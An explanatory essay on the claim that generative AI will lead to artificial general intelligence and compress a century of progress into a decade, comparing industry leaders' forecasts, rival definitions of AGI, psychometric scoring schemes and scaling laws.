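# From Generative AI to Artificial General Intelligence: The Claim of a Hundred Years of Progress in Ten

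## What is being claimed, and by whom

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a large body of examples and then produces new text, images, code or other data. Several heads of AI companies, and some researchers outside the companies, regard it as a stage on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. They say AGI is a few years off and will compress about a hundred years of scientific and technological progress into about ten. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made a version of this claim since 2024. Their versions differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

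Stable Diffusion, which turns a typed description into a picture, is an example of generative AI. A large language model (LLM) is trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris". After the further training, it can also draft a letter or work through a sum. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on an LLM. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. If a user asks an agent to fix a faulty program, it will open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, whereas a plain chatbot would only suggest a correction.

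AGI is harder to illustrate, because nobody has produced an example that everyone accepts. In a conversation at Stanford University (transcript in McDowell, 2026), Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, recalled the 1990s contest between IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, and the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He was more impressed by Kasparov, who could hold his own against the machine and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car, while Deep Blue could only play chess. An AGI would have a range of abilities like Kasparov's. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Definitions still vary so much that some commentators called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI in 2025, as the essay *AGI is not a milestone* recounts.

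### Four links

The claim has four parts, each resting on the one before:

1. Generative models lead to AGI.
2. AGI is near.
3. AGI automates research.
4. Automated research yields a century of progress in a decade.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the next.

McKinsey, the consultancy, makes a mild version of the claim that generative models lead to AGI, calling tools such as ChatGPT "just a step" towards the greater breakthrough. The bolder version is that AGI needs only larger models of the same kind. According to Singularity University, AI chief executives would have said as much a few years ago, but the belief now seems less common. Two of the field's best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, are looking for breakthroughs beyond LLMs. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, says OpenAI set progress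 towards AGI back by five to ten years (reprinted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His complaint makes sense only if he thinks AGI can be reached another way.

People can also agree on what AGI requires but disagree on when it will arrive. Hassabis told the podcast 20VC that AGI had a very good chance of arriving within five years. In the same interview, which The Decoder summarised in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he listed continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency as still missing. A reader who accepts that list but expects each item to take a decade would reject his five-year estimate. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has been bolder about dates. He told Donald Trump shortly before the inauguration of January 2025 that the industry would deliver AGI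 during the new presidential term, according to a New York Times report that Axios relayed in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025).

If AGI arrives soon, whether it automates research depends a good deal on how demanding the definition of AGI is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), defines AGI as outperforming at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a high standard for office work, but a system could meet it and still be a poor substitute for the very few people who may make the discoveries that matter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, believes that in biology a tiny number of researchers, often the same ones repeatedly, make the discoveries that drive most of the field's progress.

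Amodei avoids this gap by setting a higher threshold. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The automation of research follows almost from this definition. The difficult question is then when, or whether, such a system will exist, and he sets that question aside in the essay.

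Slow adoption is another reason why research might carry on much as before after AGI arrives. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a general-purpose system could pass any agreed threshold without immediately affecting the world, because industries need many complementary innovations before they can use it well, and people adopt those at human speed. Laboratories may adopt new tools faster than most workplaces, but people there must still change budgets, habits and equipment.

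Research could also be automated without producing a century of progress in a decade. The clearest example is particle physics, which Amodei raises even though he believes in the speed-up. Accelerator data are so scarce that physicists already have more theories than they can choose between. A million more theorists would add more theories, and they might help to get a bigger accelerator built sooner, but they would still have to wait for it.

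Because the links depend on one another, confidence in the whole claim should fall faster than people tend to expect as links are added. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier links hold, should give the whole claim about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 60 per cent a link, the figure is about 13 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

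The conclusion could also be reached without this chain. AGI might come from an architecture that owes little to LLMs, and specialised systems can speed up parts of science without AGI. AlphaFold, for example, is a Google DeepMind program built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. About fifty years of laboratory work had put some 150,000 protein structures into the main public database, by Hassabis's account in McDowell, and AlphaFold added predictions for about 200 million. Showing that LLMs will never become AGI would therefore refute this argument, but faster science could still come some other way.

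### Where the slogan comes from

"A hundred years of progress in ten" is a paraphrase. Several people have said something close to it, and the nearest wording is Amodei's.

Amodei's essay appeared in October 2024, and the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), dated 12 October, quotes its central passage. Amodei predicts there that AI will compress what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, and he calls the result the "compressed 21st century". A later passage extends the idea to neuroscience as "100 years of progress in 5-10 years". By the end of the month, *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (Losey, 2024) had rounded these ranges to 100 years of medical progress in a decade. Amodei's forecast is about biology, medicine and the brain. He lists robotics, manufacturing and energy among the things powerful AI would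 help with, but leaves them out of his detailed predictions.

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse widened the claim to all of technology in a section of their paper titled "A century in a decade". They use "technological progress" very broadly, to cover new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. To convey the scale, they imagine the years 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They then apply the same compression to the future, fitting into ten years everything one would expect by 2125 if progress kept to roughly the pace of the last century. They consider this likely once AI can stand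 in for human researchers, and suspect that "a century in a decade" may be an understatement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim could be true and Amodei's false if medicine made no progress. They count the average over all fields, and say explicitly that the century could still be reached with enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and areas of biology that rely on simulation.

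Altman's statements are looser. In an interview at the end of 2024, which Windows Central reported in *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024), he described how one would recognise superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability. It would feel to him as if superintelligence had arrived if the world's scientific progress tripled, "maybe even like 10x", so that ten years' worth of discoveries came every year. He offered this as a test and gave no date, although the headline presents it as a prediction.

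In June 2025, Altman returned to the theme in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". The sentence comes right after a remark about using AI to speed up AI research, so it probably concerns that field first, and it too is conditional. Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time that he was describing researchers who use AI to help build better AI, and was not yet claiming that the process ran by itself. The only present-day figure in the passage is hearsay from scientists, who tell OpenAI that they are two or three times more productive than before.

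Hassabis told The Guardian that he expected AGI to bring change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, "and maybe 10 times faster" (reported in August 2025 by Crouse, in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). In the same interview, PC Gamer noted, he put AGI five to ten years away. On 20VC he described the change as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". By the time of his Stanford conversation, published in June 2026, he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and had multiplied the two figures to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", which he thought was probably an underestimate.

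### Tenfold or a hundredfold

Hassabis's claim is larger than the others because it describes ten times the change of the Industrial Revolution in ten years. The speed multiple is the rate of progress divided by a stated baseline rate. A hundred years of ordinary progress in ten years is a multiple of 10. If the Industrial Revolution counts as one unit of change over a century, its rate was a hundredth of a unit a year. Ten units in ten years is one unit a year, a multiple of 100. Anyone who hears only "a decade instead of a century" will mistake Hassabis's claim for the tenfold one.

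| Version | What speeds up | Baseline | Speed multiple | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Biology, medicine, neuroscience | Human researchers without powerful AI | About 10 | Forecast, counted from the arrival of powerful AI |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | All technology and intellectual advance, on average | The last century's pace | 10 or more | Judged likely once AI can replace human researchers |
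| Altman in Windows Central, 2024 | The world's science | The pace people used to expect | 3 to 10 | A sign that superintelligence has arrived |
| Altman, 2025 | Research, chiefly on AI | Not stated | 10, or 120 for a decade in a month | A conditional |
| Hassabis in McDowell, 2026 | Impact on society | The Industrial Revolution | 100 | A rough comparison |

Even Amodei's entry covers a range of rates. Fifty years of progress in five and a hundred in ten are both tenfold speedups, but fifty in ten is fivefold and a hundred in five is twentyfold. He describes the speedup as "at least" tenfold. He also says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold rate as 100 years in one, his doubt there is about delay. Experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others, which leaves room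 for many parallel discoveries over a decade but much less room for a century's worth in a single year.

The claims also use different baselines. A hundred times the pace of the Industrial Revolution equals a hundred times today's pace only if the world now changes about as fast as it did then, and Hassabis does not say whether he thinks it does. He is also measuring impact, while the others mostly measure discovery, and the two can differ greatly. AlphaFold multiplied the number of available protein structures by more than 1,300, counting its predictions alongside laboratory results, but nobody supposes that medicine sped up by the same factor. Hassabis told the same Stanford audience that his field had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it.

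These versions also differ on when the ten years begin, and none is a firm forecast of a century of progress by 2036. Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought in 2024 could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer. If the count starts with AGI, and AGI comes in 2030 as Hassabis expects, the decade ends in 2040. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort by 2045, and perhaps much sooner, so the decade could end as late as 2055 and still fit their forecast.

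The tenfold pace is also an average over the whole decade, so a slow start would require a faster pace later. If science ran for the first five years at three times its old pace, the top of the range that Altman hears from scientists today, it would make fifteen years of progress. The remaining five years would have to produce eighty-five, at seventeen times the old pace.

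## What counts as artificial general intelligence

If the decade of fast progress begins when AGI arrives, its starting date depends on what counts as AGI. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that we had already achieved it. Five months earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent means AGI, and called a full score unlikely within a year. Models improved in those five months, but the two assessments differ mostly because they use different definitions of AGI.

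### Work and levels

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into breadth, meaning the system is good at many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning it works without a person directing each step. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows of several steps. Neither test measures how much paid work the model does better than people. The Charter's definition also leaves open whether physical work counts; if it does, AGI will require good robots.

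OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a simpler test, which defines AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow products, such as the iPhone, can also make a fortune. A very capable system might also fail the test if rivals sold something similar cheaply and kept its profits low.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Merrie Morris and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines a "Competent" system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging AGI", the level of systems from about 2024. The framework rates breadth separately,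 so AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow Virtuoso. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that only a system's results matter, not its methods, and that it doesn't need a body.

"Competent AGI" is closest to what most people mean by AGI, according to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024). MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, which requires a system to outperform 90 per cent of skilled adults, is roughly the Expert level. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model can do and how fast models improve, but still give different years for the arrival of AGI.

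Assigning a real system to a level is difficult because it requires giving the same tasks to a sample of skilled adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people and miss parts of human cognition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism *Defining AI Agents* summarises, object that the levels framework treats a system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead.

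### The psychometric score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it over more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains for machines from the theory's broad abilities, leaving out physical skills. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the AGI score is the sum.

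| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
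| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten points in each domain are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback) 1 each. GPT-5 scored 7, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. People grade by hand, using the best tests they can find for each task, so two graders may reach different totals.

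GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage because it cannot keep what it learns from one session to the next. Developers get round this by giving the model long records of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also warn against relying on their total score, because a system could reach 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage.

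No scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, takes its machine scores from the original paper. The 57 per cent score is therefore more than a year old. Astra has done very well on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the original paper classes as on-the-spot reasoning, but GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for that ability, so a perfect score would add only 3. Memory storage could add 10 and speed 7.

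### Different weights, different dates

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally but say that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues for weighting each ability by how central it is to human intelligence. People's reasoning scores, for instance, correlate more closely with their general ability than their processing speed does. His illustrative weights range from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed, and applying them to the table above gives GPT-5 a score of about 64 per cent.

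That result fits poorly with his argument. Reynolds begins by objecting that a model with no lasting memory loses too few points, but his weights reduce storage from the original 10 per cent to 7, so GPT-5 loses even fewer points for its missing memory. His other proposal addresses the problem more directly. He suggests testing the system again after a delay, without access to the earlier conversation, to see whether it retains its abilities.

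Including physical abilities makes a much larger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. Under that formula, a model with perfect cognitive scores but no sensorimotor ability would score 50 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the weights equal and objects to the adding up, which lets brilliant mathematics make up for a missing memory. He uses the generalised mean: raise each score to a power p, average the results, and take the pth root. When p is 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down harder. Scores of 100 and 25, for example, have an ordinary average of 62.5, a geometric mean (p = 0, taken as a limit) of 50 and a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 40. Fourati averages the outcome over every p from −1 to 1 and gets 24 per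 cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. (He starts from 58 per cent for GPT-5, a point above the paper's current figure.)

These choices can move the apparent date of AGI by years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their original scores reaches 100 per cent in early 2029, while one through Fourati's scores reaches it in mid-2036.

A forecast from two data points is unreliable, and Fourati's measure is especially unlikely to follow a straight line. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage with a tiny positive number and gets 16 per cent. If that score alone rose to 30 per cent, the ordinary average would gain 3 percentage points, but the geometric mean would jump to about 55 per cent. Progress on memory could therefore bring the later date forward very quickly.

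*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the ten domains in advance has the advantage that nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing where a model does well. It also notes that the ten-domain definition leaves out autonomy. A system could score 100 per cent by answering whatever people put to it and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because it never carried out a job on its own.

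### Claims that AGI is already here

Huang made his claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an episode released on 22 March 2026. He used an unusual standard, which Parameter describes as an AI able to launch a company worth $1 billion, even temporarily. As evidence he cited OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents. TechSpot reports that he also conceded that today's systems may not match human ability. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted the claim with recent research papers that say AGI has not arrived. Huang may well be right by his own standard, but a brief billion-dollar valuation depends on investors' enthusiasm as well as the AI's abilities.

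Huang declared AGI again in September, this time about Astra. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Nvidia's chips had trained the model. Fortune (2026) noted that Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent on the next trading day and said investors' disbelief was only one possible explanation. A one-day change in share price is weak evidence of whether investors believed him.

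Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative about dates. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch on 3 September he said people looking back in a couple of years would probably place the creation of AGI at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he also welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" and said he believed Astra met the bar. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* contrasts this with Huang's certainty. ARC Prize, which verified one of Astra's most striking results, said that success in closed, rule-bound puzzles did not prove AGI.

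*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest academic case that it does. It is an opinion essay that Nature invited as a Comment, and no peer-reviewed research paper seems to have made the same case. Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people. They argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery, because no person knows everything or can do every cognitive task. They also argue that it does not require a human-like mind or a body.

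They then describe three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They conclude that current LLMs meet the first two, which is already more than we ask of a person before calling them intelligent.

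*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, replies that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because a reader could accept the essay's claim, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent", and still deny that these systems can do most jobs.

Memory illustrates where Chen and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks. A person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent, which supports their view that lacking one ability need not disqualify a machine. But that person would struggle to hold most jobs or follow a research project over several months. The ability to do such work matters more for the claim of a hundred years of progress in ten.

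### Whether the term still helps

Some people think it is no longer worth arguing about whether AGI has arrived. Days before the Astra launch, Altman complained that nobody had defined AGI well and called it "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times.

Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told ABC News in *Tech companies want to build artificial general intelligence* that the "G" signalled an ambition to build a thinking machine when mainstream researchers were building specialised tools. The word "general" no longer separates the ambitious projects from the rest, because a single model can now draft a contract, repair a program and solve olympiad problems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in the same article in 2024 that people twenty years earlier would happily have accepted GPT-4 as generally intelligent, and that now "people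 want to change the test".

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and argues that researchers should give up AGI as their goal. It collects rival definitions, one of which requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

The practical questions would remain even if people stopped using the term "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues name several other milestones that could come before or after AGI, including "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research and development without human input. That milestone is more relevant than an overall score to the claim of a century of progress in a decade, and a system might reach it while still failing tests of rhythm or mental rotation.

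### The clause in OpenAI's contract

For several years, the definition also had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, a major shareholder, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. This gave OpenAI a reason to prefer a definition that was easier to meet than the one Microsoft would want. A $100 billion profit test would have suited Microsoft, because OpenAI could not have met it by declaration alone.

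The companies rewrote the clause on 28 October 2025. An expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel was supposed to decide. The companies removed the clause in April 2026, before the panel had to make that decision.

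Under the April terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030. The terms include no panel and don't require OpenAI to announce AGI. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access, though it had already done so in the April deal. Brockman could therefore speak of an AGI era in September without putting Microsoft's licence at risk.

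### One system under eight tests

A hypothetical system does most desk-based tasks about as well as the median skilled adult. It can win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. It earns full marks in nine of the ten psychometric domains but forgets every conversation once it ends, so a manager has to brief it each morning and check its work each evening. It makes its developer $20 billion a year in profit, and one customer has used it to launch a company that investors briefly valued at $1 billion.

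| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | It needs daily direction and only matches the typical worker |
| Reported profit test | No | It earns a fifth of the required $100 billion |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Yes | It matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| DeepMind's "Expert" level | No | It falls short of the 90th percentile on most tasks |
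| Hendrycks and colleagues | No: 90 per cent | It has no long-term memory storage |
| Fourati | No: about 38 per cent | The same gap counts for much more |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | It meets the first two tiers of evidence |
| Huang's standard of March 2026 | Yes | It launched a billion-dollar company |

If the developer added a full long-term memory two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues would date AGI to that year, while Chen and colleagues would date it two years earlier. The developer might still not have met the profit test, or might have met it in the meantime by finding five times as many customers for the version without full long-term memory.

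## How a generative model could become a general one

An LLM starts with one narrow skill, guessing how text continues, which alone would satisfy few of the definitions above. Developers have added two further kinds of training, extra computation for each answer, and the use of tools. Whether generative AI leads to AGI depends largely on how far these additions can extend that skill, and on how long the supply of money, chips, electricity and text they require can keep growing.

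### From text prediction to agents

Training begins with pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the internet. The model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes an early measurement in which OpenAI trained a coding model with up to 100,000 times more computation than its first version. The model solved steadily harder problems, none of which were in its original training data.

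Guessing words could teach broader skills because text covers so many subjects. To continue "3,418 + 2,765 =" correctly, a model may not be able to rely on having seen that sum before, so it does better if its parameters come to carry out addition. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an example of a fact he thought no text could teach: if someone pushes a table, an object sitting on it moves too. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer the question some of the time, and GPT-4 answered it easily. Text evidently contains more information about the physical world than LeCun thought. But training rewards only better guesses, so a shortcut that guesses equally well earns the same reward as real understanding, and many critics of this route start from that problem. Pretraining also gives no practice at some skills, such as remembering a colleague's instructions for a month.

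A model fresh from pretraining is hard to use. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Instruction tuning fixes this by having people compare the model's answers and pick the more helpful ones, then training the model to give more answers like those. This changes how the model behaves more than what it knows. 80,000 Hours credits this step with making OpenAI's GPT models truly useful but doesn't say how large the gain was. A figure would be hard to interpret, because raters' approval is both the aim of the training and the obvious way to measure its success.

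The next kind of training is reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Instead of relying on the raters, developers collect problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as maths puzzles or code that must pass tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes that sort of reasoning more likely. This hardly worked before 2023, because models made so many mistakes that they seldom reached a right answer to reinforce.

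Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, show how much changed. People with a PhD in the relevant field can answer most of the questions, while other people mostly fail even with half an hour of Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to a later model, GPT-4o. The new model scored about 70 per cent, roughly the same as the PhDs, though some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o being a better starting point than GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then got similar results with a very simple version of the method, and its model learned to backtrack and weigh several hypotheses without being programmed to.

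Developers can also use more computation on each answer without changing the model's parameters. The model writes a longer chain of reasoning, or attempts the problem hundreds of times and takes the most common answer. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought and o1 for about an hour. When OpenAI let o1 reason for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems rose steadily. But the cost rises much faster than the ability. 80,000 Hours estimates that a customer could pay 100,000 times more today to get what an ordinary query will deliver in two years.

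An agent adds scaffolding around the model, ordinary software that keeps a record of the work so far, passes the model's commands to a browser or code interpreter, and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon in early 2025, but the company's Fable 5 has finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours, about as fast as a person, using only the images on the screen. Better reasoning in the model probably explains more of that gain than better scaffolding does.

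Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99 per cent a step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. Real agents do better than these figures because they can notice some mistakes and try again, but the calculation helps explain why coding agents disappointed for most of 2025 and many engineers found them extremely useful a few months later.

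### The scaling law

Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, the average error of the model's guesses. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, meaning the number of calculations in the training run. Ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models to separate the effect of a bigger model from that of more text. Their formula is:

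L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a diary entry might begin with "Monday" or "Tuesday". A/N^a is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b the extra error from having too little text. Both shrink as N and D grow. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

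*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked those constants by recovering 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. These values imply that a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the same ratio with three ways of counting the parameters.

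Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute. The table shows the losses that the corrected formula predicts. The last column expresses each loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss | Fall in loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
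| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.530 | | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.131 | 0.399 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.955 | 0.176 | 7.1 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.878 | 0.077 | 6.5 |

Under this formula, each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than half as much as the one before, and no amount of compute would bring it below 1.817, which is equivalent to choosing among about 6.2 equally likely tokens. Because the declines shrink from the start, 80,000 Hours is too generous when it says in a note that exponentially more compute brings a linear decline in loss until the loss nears its limit.

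The bottom two rows are also extrapolations, since the largest models in the original experiments had just over 16 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) compares this formula with a newer one on runs far outside the fitted range. The two did about equally well when fitted to a full grid of training runs, but the older formula's error was about six times the newer one's when both were fitted to only a sparse set.

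Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we would not know which abilities it will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a fall from 1.955 to 1.878 might come from slightly better guesses at punctuation or from learning algebra. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, sensibly distinguishes tasks that have begun to improve with scale from those that have not. Once a task begins to improve, it usually continues to do so fairly predictably. The other tasks have no trend to extend, so we cannot use compute to predict when a model will match skilled people at every cognitive task. The report's example of a task that had not begun to improve was proving a substantial new theorem without help. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems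 in mathematics.

### The case that the drivers will keep working

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out the best-known version of this case in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He names four drivers of progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer reasoning before answering, and better scaffolding for agents. All four depend on compute and on researchers who find better ways to use it.

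By Todd's figures, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective every year. Together, these give a twelvefold annual rise in what he calls effective compute. At that rate, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by around 2028. That is the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs in 2019. Todd therefore expects major new abilities, though he does not claim to know how large the gains will be. The scaling law is a reason for caution, because a second 300,000-fold increase would reduce the loss by much less than the first did. A small reduction might still bring large new abilities, but the scaling law gives no reason to count on it.

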